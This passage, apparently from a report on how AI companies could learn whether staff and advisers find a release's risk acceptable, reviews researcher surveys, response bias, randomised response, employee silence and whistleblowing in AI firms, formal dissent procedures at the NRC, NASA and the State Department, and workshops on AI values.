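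Very few surveys ask about respondents' own limits on risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports on one that did. Its respondents worked in American national security, so they are stakeholders in AI rather than developers. Of these, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe (*p*) had reached or passed their threshold (*t*) for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This is close to asking whether *p* ≥ *t*, so, as with a show of hands, the answers don't show whether someone has a high *p* or a low *t*.

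### Slowing down

The UCL team also asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers disagreed and 29% agreed, and that the survey took place before reasoning models (systems that work through a problem in steps before answering) were available. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable were more likely both to favour speed and to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. Five percent of them named one of these worries, against 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable.

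Opinion may have moved by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure and the earlier four in ten do not establish a trend, because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher content with the present pace would reject both "as quickly as possible" and slowing down, and so would count as cautious in the earlier survey but not in this one.

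The later figure also combines two positions, slowing down and stopping. The headline would be 53% whether 46% wanted to slow down and 7% wanted to stop, or the reverse. Those who would stop might be a small minority within the majority. A company deciding how to respond would need the separate shares, the response rate and the proportion of respondents who work on frontier systems.

Signed statements are another source of evidence about developers' views. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Fortune (2026) later reported more than 1,200 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could sign because they want the option of slowing down, even if they don't want to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote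 that he signed partly because the statement helps create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

A list of signatories like this can help a hesitant employee find allies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed, so a junior colleague had less reason to fear that signing would look disloyal. Their names could also make it awkward to refuse. But the list is weak evidence of how common the view is, because employees who did not sign may disagree, be undecided or never have seen the statement.

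### Longer answers from fewer people

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about AI that automates AI research, which might lead to systems that keep designing better successors.

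Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were. Almost everyone favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them.

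Twenty out of 25 is far higher than the UCL survey's 3.4%. The question again explains part of the gap, because the interviewers raised the subject themselves, but recruitment explains more of it. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. They asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which should have widened the range of views, but nearly everyone interviewed had already thought about the subject. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that researchers at top companies worry about automating their own job "above all others". The interviews included only eleven current or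 former employees of those companies, too few to show that this is true of researchers there in general.

The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give. Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. Many of those who expected secrecy said that a released model would help competitors. A startup founder (participant 23) thought researchers overrated the chance of secrecy, because companies must show investors growing revenue and holding a model back is expensive. A bar chart would show only that the founder was one of four people in the smallest group, while the transcript also records an argument that the other participants could answer.

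How researchers classify answers can also change the result of an interview study. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants are said to expect advanced systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use", but on the chart ten people are in the internal group. The two counts may reflect slightly different questions, since someone can expect more secrecy without expecting companies to withhold everything. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help sort participants into the groups on the chart, and allowed it to answer "unsure". Participants could review their quotations before publication, but the researchers do not mention showing them their classifications.

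An older survey shows how easily a list of good practices can produce agreement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to break the model's safeguards.

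With 51 respondents, 98% means everyone but one. This agreement was useful to anyone writing rules in 2023 because it showed that the practices had support inside and outside the companies. But agreement that a company should assess risk before release doesn't show how much risk people would accept. The engineer, the physician and all ten supporters of the release could agree with all five practices and still disagree about what to do with the results.

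### Who receives the survey and who replies

The UCL team identified 165,226 people with papers on AI and related subjects in an online research archive, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The sample excluded developers who had not published there. The survey was in English only, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that it may become harder to hear from researchers as AI research moves into companies with reasons to be secretive.

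The UCL paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Fewer finished it, and the team analysed only completed responses from people who had consented.

| Study | People invited | Answers analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| Grace and colleagues | About 20,000 | 2,778 | About 14% |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | 14% |
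| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

Jakesch and colleagues have no comparable figure for most of their practitioners, because nobody knows how many people saw the call on Twitter.

A survey result is biased if people with different views reply at different rates. A low response rate does not by itself make the result wrong. Suppose 15% of a company's staff find a release unacceptable. If 5% of them answer a survey and 10% of everybody else does, objectors will make up only 8% of the replies. If the two rates are reversed, objectors will make up 26%. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would not correct either figure.

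Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the AI Impacts survey, read the questions, disliked them and declined to take part. If many others did the same, the results overrepresent people who find it reasonable to estimate the probability of extinction. The bias could also run the other way, because people who consider the subject urgent may be too busy working on it to answer surveys.

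Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. The check is useful, but it is limited to characteristics that researchers can look up for people who did not reply, which excludes whether someone privately expects a catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection affected their own sample.

Fear of an employer can also keep doubts out of a company's internal survey. An engineer might ignore the survey, or answer it and hide his doubts. Surveys that ask employees whether they have stayed silent about a safety concern are especially vulnerable, because those who have may stay silent again. This fear does not arise in a survey of the public, such as the one OpenAI has run on how its models should behave.

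### Randomised response

A promise of confidentiality protects an engineer only as long as the organiser keeps it. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed letting chance determine some of the answers, which protects respondents even if somebody leaks their answers. Later researchers developed a simpler version that uses a die.

Suppose a company draws 200 people at random from a workforce of several thousand and asks them, "Do you find the remaining risk of this release unacceptable?" Each person rolls a die that nobody else can see.

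- Anyone who rolls a one says "yes", whatever they think.
- Anyone who rolls a six says "no", whatever they think.
- Anyone who rolls a two, three, four or five answers truthfully.

Let π be the share of staff who really find the risk unacceptable. Four of the six faces lead to a truthful answer and one forces a "yes", so the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is

λ = (4/6)π + 1/6

The company knows λ from the replies and can work backwards: π = 1.5 × (λ − 1/6).

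If π is 15%, about 30 of the 200 people object. Around 20 of them roll a number that requires a truthful answer, so they say "yes". About 33 of the 200 roll a one and must say "yes" whatever their view. The company counts about 53 "yes" answers, or 26.7%. It subtracts the 16.7% expected from rolls of one, multiplies the remaining 10% by 1.5 and gets 15%.

Using the die makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 1.5 × √(λ(1 − λ)/200), or about 9 percentage points, compared with about 5 points if everybody answered a direct question honestly. The company would need nearly 700 people to get a 5-point margin with the die.

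The reason for using a die is that people may not answer a direct question honestly. If half of the objectors hid their view, a direct survey would put the figure at about 7.5%, with a narrow margin of error around that wrong number. In this example, if everyone follows the die's instructions, the die gives a smaller typical error than a direct survey once a little more than a quarter of objectors would hide their view when asked directly.

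The protection is also incomplete. The engineer can truthfully say that the die may have required him to answer "yes", but a manager who sees that answer next to his name can infer that the chance the engineer objects is 47% rather than 15%. A die that forced more answers would protect him better but make the survey's estimate less precise.

### Whether randomised response works

Researchers can test randomised response properly only when they know the truth from another source, such as a court record or an election result. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders et al., 2005) combined six studies that could check each person's answer. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. The advantage was larger for more sensitive subjects.

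*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure and compared the results with the official count. Direct questions greatly underestimated the votes against the measure. Randomised response was among the methods that came closest to the official count.

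Results were less encouraging in a larger online experiment, *More Is Not Always Better* (2018). Höglinger and Jann had 6,505 people play dice games in which the researchers could detect cheating, then asked them whether they had cheated. No version of randomised response did better than asking directly. One variant, the crosswise model, got more cheaters to admit it, but it also led more people who hadn't cheated to give answers that counted as admissions. If the researchers had compared only the total number of admissions, they might have mistaken those errors for greater honesty.

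Some people may break the rules to avoid suspicion. An employee who has no objection to the release but rolls a one is supposed to say "yes", as an objector would, and may say "no" instead. If seven of the 33 people required to say "yes" refuse, the estimate in the example falls from 15% to about 10%. John and colleagues (2018) studied this reaction in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*. In several of their nine experiments, randomised response produced lower estimates than direct questions, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a share of people.

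None of these validation studies involved AI developers, and they mostly checked what people had done. No record exists of whether an employee privately finds a risk unacceptable. A company could ask a random half of its staff directly and the other half with the die. If the die produced a much higher rate of objection, that would suggest that people were hiding objections when asked directly. Careless answers could also raise the rate, since someone who answers at random says "yes" half the time. A question with a known answer, such as whether the respondent has ever worked at a company office that does not exist, would help to detect careless answers.

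The method is of little use for the twelve advisers. The company should expect about 3.3 "yes" answers if two advisers object and 2 if none do. Chance will often move the count by one or two, so the company could not tell the two cases apart. Even in a large workforce, the company would learn only how many people object, so it would have to learn the physician's reason some other way.

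## Evidence that AI staff withhold safety concerns

Engineers who withhold an objection from a survey may also withhold it in meetings. Many people who build AI systems say they have kept quiet about a concern at least once, and some fear that speaking up would put their careers or shares at risk. The available studies do not establish what proportion of concerns go unspoken. Several also describe staff who did raise concerns but saw nothing change.

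### Silence in other workplaces

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of what to expect at AI companies. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. About 85% said they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, which might damage relationships they valued. This fear resembles the evaluation apprehension in brainstorming experiments, except that a boss also decides on pay and promotion. Some employees expected speaking up to change nothing.

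The 85% is about 34 people who had withheld a concern at least once, not the share of concerns that employees withhold. Later accounts sometimes leave this unclear. *“Prestige Tax”*, a forum post recruiting junior AI safety researchers for a survey, says that 85% of employees "withheld important information from supervisors", without mentioning that once was enough to count. The post also cites later research in which new employees were willing to speak up at first but did so less during their first year. If the same happens at AI companies, a release panel might learn more from recent recruits than their rank would suggest.

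In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, the management researcher Amy Edmondson (1999) defined *psychological safety* as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or raising a difficult issue. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety discussed errors and asked for feedback more often, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study was observational, so performing well may also have made some teams feel safer.

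Psychological safety is specific to a team, so the engineer in the example may argue freely with the four colleagues he works with every day but say nothing on a panel of twelve that includes his manager.

Edmondson had earlier found that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. An AI company that receives no objections to a release therefore cannot tell whether its staff are content with it or afraid to object, and receiving ten objections might even be a better sign than receiving none.

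### What engineers tell interviewers

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce, because they lacked the authority or their employer rewarded speed. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". She says the engineers worked in organisations where raising a concern could hurt their careers.

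Such an engineer may have told his manager about the problem and lost the argument, or he may have expected to lose and said nothing. Better protection for people who speak up would help in the second situation but do little in the first, where the manager already knows. The university's announcement does not give the number of engineers who took part or the number in each situation. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could distinguish the two situations.

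*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 technology company workers whose job is to raise ethical issues, and on observations of industry workshops and training. These workers voiced their concerns but struggled to get them prioritised, because power in their companies centred on launching products. Pressing the issues also put them at personal risk, which was especially damaging for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

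Staff whose concerns are repeatedly ignored may eventually stop raising them, even if nobody has ever threatened them. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports an emotional and moral burden on practitioners who keep raising concerns about fairness in organisations focused on rapid development.

The way a company asks for concerns also matters. *Power and Play* (2024), a study of how freely teams can criticise their own work in discussions of AI ethics, expresses doubt that checklists based on the technical side of machine learning help people raise broader objections. For example, a release form might have boxes for test coverage, security and error rates. The physician could tick all three and still have nowhere to write that the patients have not agreed to the risk.

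All of these studies depend on who is willing to talk. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) draws on interviews with only 12 practitioners. Others in relevant roles often declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns, and some who did take part skipped questions for the same reason. Interviews may therefore miss the people under the strictest confidentiality rules. They may also attract people with a grievance, who have more reason to take part.

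### The 82% survey

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity (shares or rights to shares in their company).

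The headline calls these "safety" concerns, but the question was broader. A salesperson who noticed that a demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy and said nothing would count in the 82% alongside an engineer who feared a catastrophe.

Like the 85% in the study by Milliken and colleagues, the figure counts people who stayed silent once, even if they have often spoken up since. If each worker withholds a fixed share of their concerns, independently each time, two workforces that withhold very different shares could give nearly the same survey results.

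| | Stayed silent at least once | Stayed silent more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold 10% of concerns, 17 concerns each | 83% | 52% |
| Withhold 50% of concerns, 3 concerns each | 88% | 50% |
| Movchan survey | 82% | 54% |

Managers hear nine out of ten concerns in the first workforce and half in the second. A company would need to respond very differently to the two, but the survey results don't show which one it has. Asking staff "What did you do the last time you had a safety concern?" would come closer to measuring how many concerns they withhold.

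The figure also depends on whom the agency asked. A paid online panel might include anyone who uses AI at work, while an appeal for people who had kept quiet about safety would attract those people. Without knowing how many people responded, how Movchan found them and whom it counted as an AI worker, readers can't safely apply the 82% to AI workers in general, let alone to staff at the handful of companies building the most advanced models. As a marketing agency, Movchan also benefits from a result that journalists want to report.

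Another answer suggests that the respondents may have been unusually worried. Mousicos reports that 72% would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities, while a little over half of the AI researchers in the November 2026 survey reported by Sandle favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so this comparison is tentative.

On its own, the survey shows only that some people who say they work on AI also say they have held back for fear of concrete consequences. The fear about equity is easy to understand at a company where thousands of employees hold shares worth millions of dollars.

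### Trust in internal reporting channels

Most large AI companies have a procedure for reporting wrongdoing, but it only works if staff know about it and trust it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing in the industry, interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of them did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on the reporting system.

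AIWI gives no numbers for these interviews. It also campaigns for stronger protections, so people with bad experiences are more likely to approach it. The account of the training is still useful because a company can check it. If managers do receive such notices, an engineer could reveal his doubts just by finding out how to report them.

AIWI has since designed a longer anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six frontier developers. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. To keep out impostors without identifying anyone, the organisers include questions that only an insider should be able to answer. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to detect false respondents.

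Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a dispute over restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and that Anthropic was about to publish its own. OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps.

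Employees can learn from a published policy where to report a concern, but not what happened to people who reported one before. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many of the people who made them later left the company. It adds that a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign, which fits Edmondson's finding in hospitals.

Even an excellent reporting channel may not suit a disagreement about values. These channels usually exist to expose wrongdoing, such as fraud or a breach of the company's own safety rules. The engineer could report a colleague for falsifying a test, but if he merely thinks that a 3% chance of serious failure is too high, nobody has broken a rule. Similarly, Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in Transformer's article that laws protecting people who disclose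 illegal conduct may not easily protect someone warning of a catastrophic risk that no existing law covers.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Employees can look at past cases to judge whether speaking up is dangerous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, including intelligence and energy.

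Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether cases with unclear evidence are counted as retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and the other half went outside straight away. By their final report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least 40% had been discouraged partly by a lack of trust that anyone would act on what they said, which was about as common as fear of retaliation.

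The sample contains no one who noticed a problem and kept quiet, so it cannot show how often people speak up. Beri and Baker also point out that it favours famous and successful cases. Retaliation may make a case famous, so the 57–67% figure may overstate the danger of retaliation. But employees also hear mostly about famous cases, so the engineer may overestimate the danger too, and his estimate will affect his decision even if it is wrong.

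AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and collected 22 more recent ones from AI and large technology companies. Six involve named people, all of whom tried internal channels before going outside. Some change at the company followed in all six cases. Cases where nothing changed would be less likely to appear in such a collection, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

The fear of losing equity had a real basis in at least one case. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise the company, putting at risk about $2 million in shares, which made up 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI has since removed the policy that put the shares at risk, according to The Information.

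The other 16 cases came from insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists, mostly in the year to February 2026. AIWI also cites a report that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and documents, to work out who could have seen leaked information. Employees who believe their company can search for a leaker this way will see even an anonymous conversation with a reporter as risky.

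### A statement that the boss also signs

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* seems at first to be strong evidence against the claim that AI staff withhold safety concerns. In it, 1,171 employees warned under their own names that the technology their employers were building might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control.

However, their leaders also signed, which made signing safer. Besides Pachocki and Kaplan, these leaders included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with Amodei, so the signature is little evidence of whether that engineer would disagree with him.

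The wording also made agreement easier. The statement addressed its request to the US government and attributed the speed of development to competition between companies and countries. It did not ask any company to slow down on its own, criticise any product or propose a limit on risk. Somebody could sign it and still say nothing when their manager proposed to release a model they thought unsafe.

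The 76 personal comments on the statement's website show some of the differences between signatories that its shared wording hides. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted the world to go slower. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Most of the 1,171 signatories left no comment, so readers cannot tell how many would have supported a stronger text. The page gave employees who thought the statement too weak or too alarmist no place to say so.

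### Resignations and leaks

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

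Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is mostly a value judgement. He and a colleague who stayed might agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether competitors' behaviour makes that risk acceptable. They might also differ in their estimates of how much worse the outcome would be if a rival developed the technology first.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their posts show that at least some staff could publicly contradict a reassuring picture of their employer's work under their own names.

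Both lead teams that work on safety, so their experience may not carry over to an engineer whose manager has promised a launch date. Marks's remark about seniority could mean that senior staff are more worried, perhaps because they see more of the strongest models, or that junior staff worry just as much but are less willing to tell someone who leads a team.

Resignations are a poor basis for counting dissenters. Outsiders can't tell whether an employee left for a better salary or in despair unless the employee explains, and a count of resignations misses employees who disagree but stay. Public resignations do at least provide reasons.

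Leaks have a similar limitation. The anonymous sources behind Mills's November 2026 report on staff fears at Anthropic and OpenAI may have told a journalist things they would not tell a manager. But a report about debates inside a company is also evidence that some people there voice their concerns to each other. The leaks do not show whether those concerns reach the people who decide on a release.

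### The NRC's differing professional opinions

Some government agencies have formal channels for employees who think a decision is mistaken but are not reporting wrongdoing. These channels are closer to what the engineer needs than a whistleblowing hotline is.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets an employee formally object to an agency position by filing a *differing professional opinion*. The employee first tries to resolve the matter informally, then sets out in writing which position is wrong, why, and what could happen if it stands. A small panel of colleagues who were not involved in the decision reviews the objection, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and replies in writing. The employee can appeal to a higher official and can ask the agency to publish the file.

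Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that, given new information about nearby earthquake faults, the plant was no longer operating within the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his opinion and then, in 2014, his appeal, but its officials had to answer his argument in detail, and outsiders could read both sides.

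Staff do not always raise concerns through internal channels. In 2016, seven NRC engineers who were worried about an electrical weakness at most American nuclear plants petitioned their own agency as private citizens, through a procedure open to anyone. The NRC forbids reprisals against people who file a differing opinion, but in a 2018 internal study of reprisal, some employees who had raised differing views believed that doing so had hurt them. Such beliefs do not prove retaliation in any single case, but they can discourage others from raising concerns.

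### NASA's formal dissent

NASA strengthened its procedure after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes an email that the engineer Rodney Rocha wrote but never sent, warning of grave danger. Rocha later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

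Under the rules NASA later adopted, team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and formally dissent. A dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint document that records the facts they agree on, their different positions and the reasons for each. They present it together to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. This makes going over a manager's head an ordinary step in the procedure, which removes the particular obstacle Rocha described.

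The middle option lets people distinguish acceptance from agreement, as Resnick recommends for internet standards. However, an engineer with a serious objection could also choose it to avoid being difficult.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, was willing to risk losing the vehicle and overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but did not try to block the flight because they, like Griffin, thought the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

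Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin set the right limit. The record shows that the dispute was largely about how much risk to a spacecraft was acceptable, rather than whether foam could come loose. Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people at NASA, so their dissent is weak evidence that a junior engineer would have felt able to object.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

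Disagreements about foreign policy often concern values as much as facts. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with a policy and cannot get a hearing in the usual way. An employee writes a message, alone or with others, and sends it to the department's policy planning staff. The staff pass it to the secretary of state and other senior officials, then send a substantive reply, normally within a couple of months. The rules forbid reprisals and exclude complaints about pay and other personnel matters.

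Most messages attract no publicity, but a few have become widely known. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not change his policy. In January 2017, about a thousand employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The government fell about a month later, during the evacuation.

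These messages reached the top of the department, unlike the concerns of many engineers in the Manchester interviews, but they seldom changed policy immediately. The officials who receive a dissent have often helped make the policy it criticises, and the department has no panel like the NRC's to judge the argument before they do.

The ban on reprisals has not always reassured people either. After the 2017 message, the White House press secretary said that the diplomats "should either get with the program or they can go". In 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, lost his post soon after forwarding one of the earliest dissents, which condemned American silence about mass killings in what is now Bangladesh.

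An AI company could combine parts of these procedures. An independent panel could review the engineer's doubts about the test results, and executives could learn from a joint statement of the facts that he also accepts less risk than his manager. He would still have to sign his name, as dissenters in all three agencies generally do. The physician could not use any of these channels as they stand, because they are for an organisation's own staff and she is an outside adviser.

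## Observations of workshops on AI values

The physician cannot use a staff dissent channel, but the company could invite her to a workshop on values. Participants usually discuss what is at stake in a concrete case, then produce something the organisers can use, such as a list of commitments or a sketch of a new feature. Observers can record which arguments come up and how the group responds, but they can rarely tell whether a workshop changed anyone's mind or product, because few studies have a comparison group or ask participants for their private opinions afterwards.

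### A diary before the discussion

*Co-Constructing Alignment* reports a trial of its diary method with 12 researchers who used language models in their work. For two weeks, participants used an online form to record incidents in which a model's answer did not fit the situation. They noted what they had asked for, what was wrong with the answer, how they reacted and how the incident ended. They then met in groups of three for about three hours, one group in person and three online.

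1. Each participant describes two diary entries.
2. Participants work out, first alone and then together, why each incident mattered and which values were at risk. The facilitators offer no list of values, so as not to suggest answers.
3. The group sorts the incidents into clusters and picks one kind of problem to work on.
4. The group turns that problem into a goal by completing a sentence about what a language model should let them do.
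5. Participants choose pictures that suggest ways of dealing with the model, and the group draws words such as "guiding" or "questioning" from them. Each person then sketches buttons, sliders or displays that would support those actions.

Many of the incidents were practical failures. Models invented sources, offered broken code as a fix, and answered a broad question about antislavery movements with mostly American material. One participant asked for advice on handling distress during a study, and the model suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would make the research less true to lived experience. That participant's group later adopted the goal of working carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people, so the participant's concern seems to have reached the group's result.

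Participants often named research integrity and reliability as the values at risk, and some added personal commitments such as sustainability and respect. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability could conflict, and wrote both into its goal. The proposals included a world map showing where an answer's material came from, a slider for weighing competing values, and a daily limit on use. Some participants thought the right response was sometimes not to use the model at all. They might not have been able to say this in a questionnaire about better controls.

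Participants record their judgements in the diary before anyone speaks, as in the silent writing stage of the nominal group technique, but they have two weeks and can write just after something goes wrong. The physician could note each answer that a frightened patient might misread, instead of trying to remember one in the meeting. The organisers also get a record of what each person thought before hearing the others.

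A rare concern can still get lost in the later steps, because someone with five diary entries presents only two, and the group then works on a single kind of problem for the rest of the session. The researchers transcribed the sessions but mainly analysed what participants had written and drawn, and they acknowledge that this may underrepresent how people interacted. If one participant talked another out of writing something down, the findings might not show it. The design has no private questionnaire at the end, so we cannot tell whether participants agreed with their group's goal or only went along with it.

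### A checklist designed with product teams

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. While they did 14 interviews, some of the team drafted a checklist covering six stages of a system's life, from the first idea to changes after launch. In 90-minute workshops, participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, add or remove, and put coloured dots on items their team would find especially easy or difficult.

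The first round had 19 participants in eight workshops. The second had 21 participants in 19 workshops, so at least 17 people must have been the only participant in their workshop. Such sessions are a good way to collect individual objections because no colleagues are listening, but they can't show what a team would do with an objection when discussing the list together.

Practitioners described work on fairness as improvised and dependent on a few committed individuals. According to *Power and Play*, some feared that pressing the issue would harm their careers or get them labelled troublemakers. They thought a checklist could support these individuals if it fit the team's routine and the company's culture. An engineer could then point to an official item and raise a problem as part of the procedure.

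The workshops led to a usable document, Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*. The researchers had asked practitioners how they imagined using such a list, so the answers cannot show whether teams that use it build fairer systems. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work, because general-purpose tools often lack the detail a particular product needs.

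### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google has run a much larger programme. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) look back on more than 70 workshops that reached about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. The workshops aim to get engineers to see ethical questions as part of their job, without imposing a particular ethical framework on them, according to *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023).

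Facilitators first talk to the person who asked for the workshop, then write a story set in a future where the team's technology raises ethical problems. Over one or two days, participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to misuse the product. They discuss which values are at stake and draft "responsibility objectives", such as an investigation or a design change, for the team's ordinary planning documents.

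Senior people repeatedly dominated the discussion, especially in teams with a strong technical lead. Some teams that worked well together agreed before they had explored the question properly. Calling on quiet participants sometimes produced only short, reluctant answers.

In one workshop, a senior manager took over early and used the ethical questions to justify decisions the team had already made. During the time for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat, where junior colleagues could read them before finishing their own. In response, the facilitators collected written answers before the next discussion, invited junior staff by name to contribute, and gently discouraged the manager from speaking for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging his earlier points.

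This fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people conform less after writing down their own answer. But the facilitators changed several things at once, and the junior engineers may have grown more comfortable during the day. An organiser who relies on silent writing in an online meeting should probably switch off the chat.

Lange and colleagues report that teams that put their objectives into planning documents kept paying attention to them in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterward. In one case, a corporate restructuring made the objectives obsolete, but a presentation and an internal website from the workshop kept the discussion going.

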